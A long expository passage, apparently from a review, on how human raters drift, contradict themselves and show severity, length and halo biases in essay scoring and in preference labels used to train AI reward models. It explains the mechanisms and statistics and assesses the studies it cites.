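Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state and interpret borderline cases similarly. But the long gaps were concentrated in the late batches, which fell near university deadlines, so the data can't separate the effect of the gaps from tiredness or stress. The students couldn't see each other's labels, but if they sometimes sat together and talked, one would also expect near-perfect agreement on items they labelled within a minute of each other.

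### The pull of the previous text

A rater who has just read a brilliant essay may find the next one disappointing and mark it down. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The opposite, assimilation, occurs when a high score raises the one after it. If essays arrive in random order, contrast produces a negative correlation between a rater's successive scores, and assimilation a positive one.

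Early experiments on essay scoring found a contrast effect. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) describes one in which Hales and Tokar had college students score the same mediocre essays after either good or poor ones. The mediocre essays scored higher after the poor ones. Most of these experiments used inexperienced raters who scored only a few texts. In 2011, Attali found the opposite effect, assimilation, among professional raters on a large standardised test. Their scores shifted towards the scores they had just given, and the shift was smaller when more time had passed between essays.

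*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* analysed an English examination for university entrance in a Chinese province. Over five days, 88 raters scored 67,500 essays on a 20-point scale, and a computer distributed the essays at random. The more high scores (16 or above) a rater had given to the previous nine essays, the higher the next score tended to be. The paper's model predicted 1.8 more points after nine high scores than after none, but nine in a row was rare. In a more ordinary comparison, four high scores rather than one raised the predicted score by about 0.6 of a point, or 13% of a standard deviation.

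The effect was weaker in raters who had worked on more examinations and stronger in those whose scores more often differed from a colleague's by enough to require a third reader. Seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect.

A positive correlation doesn't prove that one score influences the next, though. The statistical model gave each rater a constant severity, but a rater who is lenient all morning and severe all afternoon will also give high scores in clusters. Suppose a rater's scores scatter around a current standard with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the standard itself wanders slowly with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose too that no text has any influence on the next. When the average of the last nine scores is one point higher, the next score will still be higher by about

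0.3² / (0.3² + 1²/9) = 0.45 points

If raters are reacting to what they have just read, the last score should predict the next one best and the ninth-last very little. If their standard is slowly wandering, all nine should predict it about equally well. The Chinese study combined the nine scores into one proportion, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

Contrast also occurs outside the laboratory. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* used data from real admission and hiring processes in which candidates were assigned to evaluators and time slots almost at random. Evaluators rated a candidate lower when the previous one was strong, and the negative correlation between an evaluator's successive votes reached 40%. However, the clinical exam study found no such effect.

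*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* suggests that assimilation is more likely when the items are similar and the judges are confident and tired. Those conditions would be more likely in a week of rating essays on one topic than in a series of interviews, but none of these studies varied them to test their effect.

Either effect mostly adds noise when the essays are in random order, because every candidate is equally likely to follow a brilliant essay. The effect biases scores when the order isn't random, for instance if all the essays from a strong school arrive together.

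### Retreat to the middle

Supervisors often check raters by how closely they agree with a second rater, which gives raters who want to do well on the check a reason to avoid extreme scores. In the ACT data described earlier, about seven essays in ten received a 3 or a 4. A rater who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would therefore be within one point of the second rater at least 70% of the time.

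Conscientious raters face a milder version of the same incentive. Suppose the average score is 3.5, and one rater's impressions have the same spread as a colleague's scores and correlate with them at 0.7. If an essay strikes the rater as a 6, the best forecast of the colleague's score is 3.5 + 0.7 × 2.5, or 5.25, so a rater trying to match the colleague will give a 5. If the colleague reasons the same way, the best forecast moves still closer to the middle.

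If this mechanism is at work, the spread of scores should shrink while their average stays about the same and exact agreement rises. QWK is harder to inflate in this way, because the disagreement expected by chance falls along with the observed disagreement. If both raters give only 4s, they agree perfectly, but QWK is undefined (0/0). Check essays that deserve a 1 or a 6 show directly whether raters are retreating to the middle of the scale.

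The evidence that monitoring causes drift is indirect. Myford and Wolfe found changes in scale use that fit this explanation, but they did not compare different kinds of monitoring. To test it properly, researchers would need to judge some raters on agreement and others on accuracy against known scores, then compare how widely each group spread its scores.

### Team leaders and training groups

Raters learn much of what a rubric means by discussing examples with a leader, and can pick up the leader's interpretation. Ratings would then be more alike within a team than between teams.

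The English A-level study described earlier found this pattern and also shows how a supervisor's checks can hide the problem. Baird and colleagues compared two checks on the same raters. In one, raters marked photocopied scripts for which the principal examiner had set the correct marks. In the other, supervisors re-marked the raters' scripts and could see the marks the raters had given.

When raters were compared with the principal examiner, the variance between teams was nearly three times the variance within teams, but when they were compared with their supervisors, it was only about two-thirds of the within-team variance. Raters also looked more accurate against the supervisors' marks. On papers with holistic scoring, their median error was 2.0% of the maximum mark, compared with 2.7% against the principal examiner's marks. Baird and colleagues attribute this to supervisors being influenced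 by the marks they could see. A supervisor who shared the team's mistaken standard would also fail to notice the mistake.

The differences arose even though the supervisors had already agreed the marks on the training scripts with the principal examiner. The data are good evidence that groups form their own standards in training. But they come from the start of the marking period and record the size of errors without their direction, so we can't learn much from them about whether supervisors keep moving those standards afterwards.

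### Criteria that change with the examples

Raters can also change their minds about what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". In its experiment, nine practitioners who had built products with language models judged a model's output as good or bad. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners also chose criteria for automatic checks meant to reproduce their judgements.

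Five of the nine raters wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any answer in which an extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two twice marked an answer as bad, despite not thinking it was, only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which would make the rater look stable in the data.

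The paper argues that people's criteria might not settle even with more time, because people fit them to the outputs they see and a different model can produce new kinds of output. That is a reasonable inference, but participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes and were inventing their own criteria. Essay raters start with a rubric and examples that experts have already scored, so they should have less to redefine.

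New criteria may also be too specific to the examples that prompted them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria that people wrote before and after seeing a model's outputs, and asked whether the changes were genuine or a form of overfitting. Testing the criteria on new outputs would help to answer this. Even if someone added a criterion after seeing one odd answer, it should still separate good answers from bad ones in a batch they haven't seen.

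A standard can move without anyone deciding to change it, because the mix of cases has changed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged whether dots were blue or purple, and began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. Participants also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and became more inclined to call research proposals unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist.

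As a chatbot improves, an annotator who flags its bad answers could drift in the same way. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed and the annotator flags the worst 20%. If a new model raises average quality by half a standard deviation, an annotator with a fixed standard would flag only 9%. An annotator who judges each answer relative to the others would still flag 20%, so the flag rate would not show the improvement.

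But rarity can also have the opposite effect and make people miss targets. This is the usual worry in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where well under 1% of cases contain a target (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that the direction can depend on feedback. When targets are rare, people who learn after every case whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a target, while people without feedback tend to become readier.

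Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common, though the evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.04). *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found the same widening in judgements about symptoms, but the effects were small. Annotators seldom learn whether each label was right, so their standards are more likely to widen than to narrow. None of these experiments involved rating prose.

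### Telling learning from error

Some drift is improvement. The new markers in the 2008 English writing test began too severe and moved towards the correct standard. Another rater might move just as far in the same direction and get worse. This invented example has two raters who gave identical scores in autumn and rescored the same essays in spring:

| Essay | Experts' score | Both raters, autumn | Rater 1, spring | Rater 2, spring |
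|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Both raters changed two scores, and the average for each fell from 4.0 to 3.5, which is also the experts' average. Their drift looks the same until each score is compared with the experts' score, which shows that Rater 1 has learned to score every essay correctly, while Rater 2 now gets all four wrong instead of two. So a supervisor needs to compare each rater's errors on each text before and after the drift, as well as the averages.

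The supervisor also needs to know how much scores change by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between two chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. This could happen even if their standards hadn't moved. If a person with fixed preferences picks the answer they like better 80% of the time, two independent choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

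Drift should change more labels in one direction than the other. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label rhetorical contrasts in research papers and secretly repeated 80 items for each. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 the same label both times. That person changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise rather than drift.

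The other annotator kept 67 labels on the repeated items, but called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next. The annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each, which suggests a jump between sessions rather than a gradual trend. The repeats couldn't confirm this because only two items changed to "annoying" and none changed back.

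The choice of texts affects which kinds of drift a supervisor can see. Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes sets with an equal number of texts from each score category and sets that follow the original score distribution. Equal sets contain more texts at the ends of the scale, where it shows if raters have drifted toward middle scores. Proportional sets give a better estimate of how much the programme's average score has moved.

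*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether annotators learn as they work. Its 25 annotators, who included psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, identified techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and the annotators became more certain of their answers. Agreement rose slightly among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and stayed flat among the rest. On average across the techniques, annotators kept only 65% of their original labels.

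The researchers then gave a language model 30 labelled examples and tested how well it reproduced the labels from the main round. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical labels), it scored 0.536 when the examples had the later labels and 0.521 when they had the earlier ones. Markiewicz and colleagues conclude that the annotators, especially the experts, probably became more competent.

That may be true, but the same annotators produced the labels in the test. They had also attended a session to clear up technical misunderstandings after the first 30 dialogues and before the main round. The later labels could match the main round better because the annotators had settled on the same conventions, whether or not those were right. Without independent reference labels, the results can't show whether the annotators became more accurate or only more consistent with each other.

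Reference labels help only if they reflect the current criteria. Suppose annotators decide halfway through a project that an answer can contain mostly proper nouns instead of only proper nouns, and the developer agrees. Their later labels will look wrong when compared with the old reference labels. The developer then needs to create new reference labels and redo the labels from before the change.

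## Which rater errors survive in preference data

If a rater only has to say which of two answers is better, becoming harsher may not change the choice, because the harsher standard applies to both answers. But if the rater starts to give more credit for length, the choice can change when one answer is longer.

### Why severity cancels and a liking for length does not

Suppose a rater values a text at

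value = quality + b × length − severity

Here b is the credit the rater gives for each extra unit of length, beyond anything the length adds to the quality. A unit could be a hundred words. When the rater compares a long answer with a short one, the difference in value is

value(long) − value(short) = difference in quality + b × difference in length

The rater's severity is the same in the values of both answers, so subtracting one value from the other removes it. This works however harsh the rater is, and even if their severity drifts from hour to hour, as long as the same severity applies to both answers when the rater chooses between them. The length term disappears only if the two answers are equally long.

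The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in value between two answers into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose a short answer has a quality of 1 and a longer one has a quality of 0.5. For simplicity, the short answer's length counts as 0 and the longer one's as 1.

| Rater | Value of short answer | Value of long answer | Difference | Chance of choosing the long answer |
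|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0, b = 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Severity 1, b = 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Severity 1, b = 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 57% |

One logit of extra severity lowers both answers' values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the worse answer more likely to win than the better one. The two are equally likely to win at b = 0.5, where the credit for length exactly offsets the lower quality.

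When a judge decides which of two examination scripts is better, the judge's severity drops out of the comparison, as Andrich showed in 1978. This requires no statistical correction. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how British examination boards checked whether their grades were equivalent. Judges used to decide whether a script from another board was above, at or below the standard for a grade, so the result depended on where each judge thought the standard lay. In the 1990s the boards began asking judges to compare pairs of scripts instead.

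Bramley adds the condition that judges must share an idea of what makes one script better than another. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, also say that individual judges' bias is unimportant only if the judges apply shared criteria. In their study, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays in pairs, and the resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97. But, as with agreement between essay raters, the reliability could have been just as high if every judge had given the same undeserved credit for length.

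Centrality also largely disappears when raters have to choose, because there is no scale whose middle they can overuse. Random error remains and pulls choices towards an even split. Biases matter most when two answers are about equally good. With no difference in quality, a rater with b = 0.2 chooses the longer answer 55% of the time, and one with b = 0.8 chooses it 69% of the time. A reward model learns almost nothing about quality from such pairs, but it learns a good deal about what raters like when they have no better reason to choose.

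### What happens when early and late labels are pooled

Suppose annotators begin a project with b = 0.2 and finish it with b = 0.8, and the developer puts all their labels into one dataset. If half the labels come from each period, the longer answer in the example wins 50% of its comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will give the two answers the same score, although the shorter one is better by 0.5.

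The reward model has in effect learned a weight of 0.5, which may not have been any rater's weight on any day. If three-quarters of the labels come from the later period, the longer answer wins 54% of the time and the learned weight is about 0.65. For modest changes like these, the learned weight is close to the raters' average weight over all the labels, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change it.

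Timing can make this problem worse, because developers often collect labels in batches from the latest version of the model. If the model's answers get longer during the project while annotators increasingly favor length, annotators will judge most of the long answers after their preference has grown. The reward model will then learn its strongest preference for length from the kind of answer that the policy now produces.

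### When severity comes back

Some preference data doesn't come from a person choosing between two answers. A developer may have ratings of single answers and infer that the answer with the higher rating is the better one. If different people supplied the two ratings, the difference between them is

difference in quality + b × difference in length + (severity of the short answer's rater − severity of the long answer's rater)

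and the last term no longer cancels. Suppose raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 of a point, as in the earlier example of a pass mark. The difference between two randomly chosen raters then has a standard deviation of 0.42. If one answer deserves 0.2 of a point more than the other, differences in severity alone will reverse the inferred preference about 32% of the time.

If answers are assigned to raters at random, these reversals are noise and average out over many pairs. They become a bias if, for example, one team rates all the answers from an old model and a harsher team rates all the answers from a new one. A single rater who scores the two answers weeks apart can cause the same problem by drifting in between.

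*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that when items are rated in random order, drift shifts the level for every group of texts alike. Comparisons between groups are therefore less exposed to drift than absolute rates.

Separate ratings can also be less reliable for reasons other than severity. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged six candidate answers to each of 300 requests for advice. The researchers built preference pairs from each judge's verdicts and checked how often the other judge preferred the same answer. The judges agreed on 87% to 90% of pairs built from direct comparisons with a reference answer, but on only 47% to 53% of pairs built from separate scores.

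Each judge scored both answers in a pair, so a constant difference in severity between judges can't explain this result. More likely, the separate scores were noisy, and selecting the pairs with the largest gaps also selected many of the largest errors. The judges were language models, and people may not lose as much when they score answers one at a time.

Letting annotators declare a tie brings back another personal standard, which is how big a difference must be to count. Bramley notes that judges who call many pairs equal can hide real differences between examination boards, which is why the British studies made judges choose, by tossing a coin if necessary. In preference data, suppose two annotators both see a difference of 0.4 between two answers. One states a preference whenever the difference is above 0.3, while the other calls anything below 0.6 a tie. If the developer discards ties,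 the first annotator has more influence on the reward model.

In a three-day repeat test, people who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore used only the "much better" labels to test reward models. But with so few comparisons, the gap could easily be chance. Using only those labels also gives more weight to annotators who say "much better" readily.

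### Severity in ratings of AI systems

Developers also use ratings to decide which of several models is best, and rater severity can distort these comparisons as it can distort examination results. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected for its 2020 research on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, several kinds of language model and a rule that copied each article's first three sentences.

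At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, far below the 0.83 for ACT essays. The comparison exaggerates how much these raters disagreed, because 7s made up a large share of most raters' scores, and kappa tends to be low when scores bunch together. On accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

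The many-facet Rasch model identified three mostly lenient raters and three mostly severe ones, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these rater effects changed the ranking of the systems. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of the human-written summaries too.

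The new ranking is less convincing than the evidence that raters differed. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every system's average by roughly the same amount, and the ranking should hardly have changed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate Rasch model for each system, because they could not estimate a single model that included the systems as a facet. Separate models give each rater a different severity for each system, and their scales need not share a common zero. Apparent harshness towards one system could therefore be a real difference in quality. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

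A change in ranking also needs a check against chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used quadratic weighted kappa to rank language models that score essays, before and after correcting for severity. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could have produced one of up to about 0.107. The study found that severity mattered when people used the scores as absolute measures, but could not show that it affected which judge ranked best.

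OpenAI trained its reward model on direct comparisons, in which a rater's severity cancels out, and not on the summaries that its raters scored. The reanalysis therefore bears on whether OpenAI could tell which of its models was best, not on whether severe raters distorted the training.

The clearest example of severity misleading a developer comes from a company whose AI agent holds live job interviews. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 recordings that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. The reviewers checked nine aspects of each interview, such as long pauses, interruptions and frozen video. One reviewer scored recordings from every batch, and a second joined in late May and then scored about half of each batch. On recordings from the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's.

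The stricter reviewer's growing share of the recordings hid an improvement in the agent. Between 9 May and 10 August, the average raw score rose by 0.13 standard deviations, but the average adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.48. By August the stricter reviewer was scoring 112 of the batch's 260 recordings, or 43%, and 43% of the 0.79 gap between the reviewers is 0.34, nearly all the difference between the two averages. Over the whole period, raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while adjusted scores rose by 0.102. The first reviewer's scores alone rose by a similar 0.124 a month, so the result does not depend on the adjustment.

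It could still depend on the first reviewer's standard, since the scores would not reveal a shift that both reviewers shared. Zhang and Esposito cite support tickets as separate evidence, because complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. But the mix of job applicants also changed during the summer, and the new applicants might have been less likely to complain.

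If the company had asked one reviewer to compare a May interview with an August interview and choose the better one, the 0.79 would have mattered much less, though it might not have vanished. The second reviewer gave scores 1.40 standard deviations lower on pauses but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. The reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen but disagreed on how long a pause was too long. A stricter limit on pauses lowers the score of a hesitant interview but not a brisk one, so it would change the outcome of a comparison between them. Part of the apparent difference in severity is a difference in what the two reviewers cared about, and comparing interviews side by side doesn't remove that part.

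The gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more than chance would explain. A company that measured the gap once and subtracted that amount from every later batch would therefore correct some of them by the wrong amount.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

The calculations so far have assumed that each rater has a preference to record, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have none. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from research on opinion polls, where people answer questions they have no view on because the interviewer expects an answer. To look for such answers, they searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once.

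PRISM is a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items in it that the same annotator had scored, and in 136 of those pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The dataset can't show how common such examples are. In 71 of the 136 pairs, the chatbot's answers were not identical, so different scores may have been correct. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model, and the researchers had selected all 44 because the scores differed. The estimated rate also depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, there are 43,933 pairs and 55% are inconsistent, instead of 683 pairs and 20%.

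Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 contradictions as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the content rather than observing it in the annotators. As they acknowledge, an annotator with no opinion and one with a very unstable opinion can produce the same scores.

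In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, from 0 to 100. No annotator rated the same request twice, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The share was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

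The two reactor requests also had different averages, 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording moved many annotators in the same direction, and averaging over more annotators would not have removed the effect. But the study had only three such pairs, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, so it doesn't show how large wording effects usually are.

The paper also claims that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Annotators with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. In a simulation with five annotators per request, using only these more consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 requests. The researchers measured inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's ratings in general. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and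 an annotator who correctly rates them differently will get a higher inconsistency score. The result is therefore weak grounds for removing annotators with high scores.

Both datasets contain ratings, so their findings are harder to apply to preference data. A rater who feels generous on Monday and grumpy on Thursday might score the same answer 80 and then 40, yet prefer it to the same alternative both days. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used comparisons, so it is more direct evidence, and its ten participants often changed their choices too.

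When two answers are equally good, annotators without an opinion may choose one for a reason that has little to do with quality, such as length or a pleasant tone. Those choices would consistently mislead a reward model, whereas random choices would only add noise to the preference dataset.

### Could working conditions change what annotators prefer?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes one reason many annotators' preferences might shift together. Some annotators read distressing material for long periods, with high workloads and little support. The paper hypothesizes that people under this strain favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation more than they would in a calmer state.

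The arithmetic is the same as for pooling early and late labels. If p₀ is the usual chance of choosing the more comforting answer, f is the share of labels from annotators under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that chance, the pooled chance is

p = p₀ + f × δ

If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. To fit that split, a reward model has to score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other. The one-fifth share and the 15-point shift are illustrative, because nobody has measured either.

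Shared working conditions make this shift harder to detect, though they don't change its size. Annotators who work in the same office under the same manager are likely to make similar choices, so each extra person adds less information. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between choices within a group, and together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. If each person makes one choice, the estimated percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to reliably detect a shift of 3 points.

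The usual test of a reward model wouldn't reveal the shift either. Developers check whether the model predicts human choices held out from training. If those choices come from the same strained annotators, a model that has learned their bias will score well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that any of this has happened. The research and reporting they cite on psychological strain are mostly about content moderators and people who label harmful material, not people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, but public sources don't show how many.

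The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that the longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer validating answers. Testing this requires companies' internal records, and even then a rising trend might have another cause, such as the general tendency of ratings to become more positive with repetition. Randomly assigning annotators to distressing or neutral material, then having them all judge the same pairs, would provide much stronger evidence.

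The other four predictions concern the behaviour of chatbots, so outsiders can examine them. If the hypothesis is right, affected models should be especially validating when users are distressed or lonely, but not when they ask factual questions. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should also spend longer on validation before suggesting help, and respond to ambiguous safety prompts with support more often than with a standard refusal. But a company might have designed its chatbot to behave this way. The paper's planned pilot study would check whether its measures of validation are reliable, but could not show that annotators' strain caused the behaviour.

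### What public preference datasets leave out

A typical public preference dataset contains the prompt, the two answers and a label for the preferred one. An outsider can use these to check how often annotators chose the longer answer, but longer answers may win because they really are better. Suppose each unit of length goes with an average gain in quality of g, and annotators give it undeserved credit of b. The outsider can then estimate only the sum g + b from the choices.

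Changes in raters' preferences over time are hard to distinguish from changes in the text they rate. If annotators choose the longer answer more often in June than in March, they may have grown fonder of length, or the newer model may have started to use the extra words better. The simplest way to separate these explanations is to include some of the March pairs in the June batch, as testing programmes do with old essays.

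Detecting a rise in b would not take many repeats. For pairs like the one in the first example, about 175 independent judgements in March and 175 in June would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that annotators see 5% to 8% of their items twice. In their example, 10,000 labels cost 50 cents each, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

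Detecting a change in b is only the start, since the developer also needs to know where it came from. Different questions require different records:

| Question | What the dataset must contain |
|---|---|
| Do some annotators give more credit for length than others? | An identifier for each annotator, and pairs that several annotators judged |
| Has the average annotator's liking for length changed? | Dates, and the same pairs judged at different times |
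| Did individuals change, or did new people replace them? | Dates, annotator identifiers and repeated pairs |
| How often does one person make the same choice twice? | Annotator identifiers and repeated pairs |
| Do all annotators share a bias that never changes? | Trustworthy outside judgements of quality |

Few public datasets have everything listed in any one of the first four rows. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because they could find similar items that the same person had rated. They say that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or dates they needed. By contrast, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that dates are often available, but that annotator identifiers are not reliably present. Datasets usually don't record what annotators had read earlier, how long they had been working or when they took breaks.

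Some preference datasets do identify their raters. The Rasch analysis was possible because OpenAI's summary ratings include this information. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a separate reliability for each annotator in MultiPref, a public preference dataset. The average was 0.646, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few had much lower estimates, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for the method to work.

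Even with good annotator identifiers, a developer without known right answers can estimate annotators' reliability only from how well their choices fit with everyone else's. If most annotators give too much credit for length, the few who don't will look unreliable, and giving them less weight will strengthen the bias.

Nobody outside the AI companies can measure whether the annotators whose choices trained a particular chatbot came to favor long answers more, changed their preferences when a new contractor took over, or chose differently after a week of distressing prompts. The companies could find out if they kept annotator identifiers and dates and showed some pairs more than once.

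## Halo and fluency: when good prose raises every other rating

A rater who admires an essay's prose may also give its argument a higher score than it deserves. This is a halo effect, in which one impression of a text influences ratings of its separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the error in 1920, after finding that raters seemed to think of a person as generally good or generally poor. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, cites Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 cadets. The correlations between supposedly separate qualities ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

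Thorndike studied the halo effect in ratings of people, but it may have turned up first in ratings of writing. Psychology Concepts' *Halo Effect* credits Frederic Wells with first observing it, in a 1907 study of literary merit.

### True halo and illusory halo

Separate qualities can occur together. Pupils who read a lot may argue better and spell better, so an accurate rater will give many of them high scores for both. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call this true halo, as distinct from illusory halo, in which rater bias makes the scores similar. The distinction goes back to a 1981 review by William Cooper.

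The correlation between two sets of ratings can't show which kind of halo is present. Suppose every essay has an argument worth A and language worth L, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. One rater scores both accurately, and in the essays this rater reads, A and L have a correlation of 0.6. Another rater reads essays in which A and L are unrelated. This rater scores language accurately but lets it affect the score for argument:

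argument score = A + 0.75 × L

The correlation between this rater's two scores is 0.75 / √(1 + 0.75²), which is also 0.6.

We can tell the two raters apart experimentally by improving an essay's language enough to raise L by one point while leaving its argument unchanged. The accurate rater's argument score stays the same, and the biased rater's rises by 0.75.

A low correlation doesn't rule out halo either. Students who are still learning English may know a subject well but write about it badly. If argument quality (A) and language quality (L) had a correlation of −0.6 in their essays, a rater who added 0.6 of a point to the argument score for each point of language would produce argument and language scores with no correlation.

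The correlations between real ratings also depend only weakly on true halo, the actual correlation between the qualities being rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo, and only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between their ratings. *Nature and consequences of halo error* later called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had found a way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

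For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm and respectful towards students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students watched one version. Most who saw the warm version rated his appearance as appealing, while most who saw the cold version rated it as irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent also differed.

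The lecturer might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both films, so the original difference must have come from what viewers heard. However, a silent film can't show whether he also softened his accent.

Most of the students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters whether good prose swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out if it did.

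Nisbett and Wilson describe two ways a halo can arise. People can use a general impression to guess at something they know little about, or the impression can change how they judge something they can see for themselves. With a text, a rater who hasn't checked the facts may assume that such a good writer got them right, and a rater who has read the whole argument may still think it stronger than it is. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that comes close to the second case. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

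### Halo in separate scores for the same essay

One way to look for halo in essay scores is to have some raters score only one quality. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, had six groups of raters score students' expository essays. Four groups each scored a single quality, one group scored several, and one gave an overall score. The researchers found evidence of illusory halo when the same person gave several scores. At best, the separate scores seemed to reflect two distinguishable qualities.

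This design can miss part of the problem. If good grammar also sways the people who score only arguments, their scores will correlate with other people's grammar scores, and the analysis will count that correlation as true halo. Detecting this influence requires changing an essay's grammar without changing its argument.

*Pursuing fair writing assessment*, by Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, reviews several experiments that varied one quality of essays by older pupils learning English and tested whether ratings of other qualities changed. In one, from 2021, Jansen and colleagues made two versions of each of four essays, one with about one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with about seven. Trainee teachers gave the versions with more errors lower scores for supporting arguments, completing the task, organising paragraphs, grammar and vocabulary. The scores for introductions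 and conclusions did not change significantly. In other experiments, Vögelin and colleagues found that better vocabulary raised scores for grammar, and that better organisation raised scores for every other criterion, including spelling.

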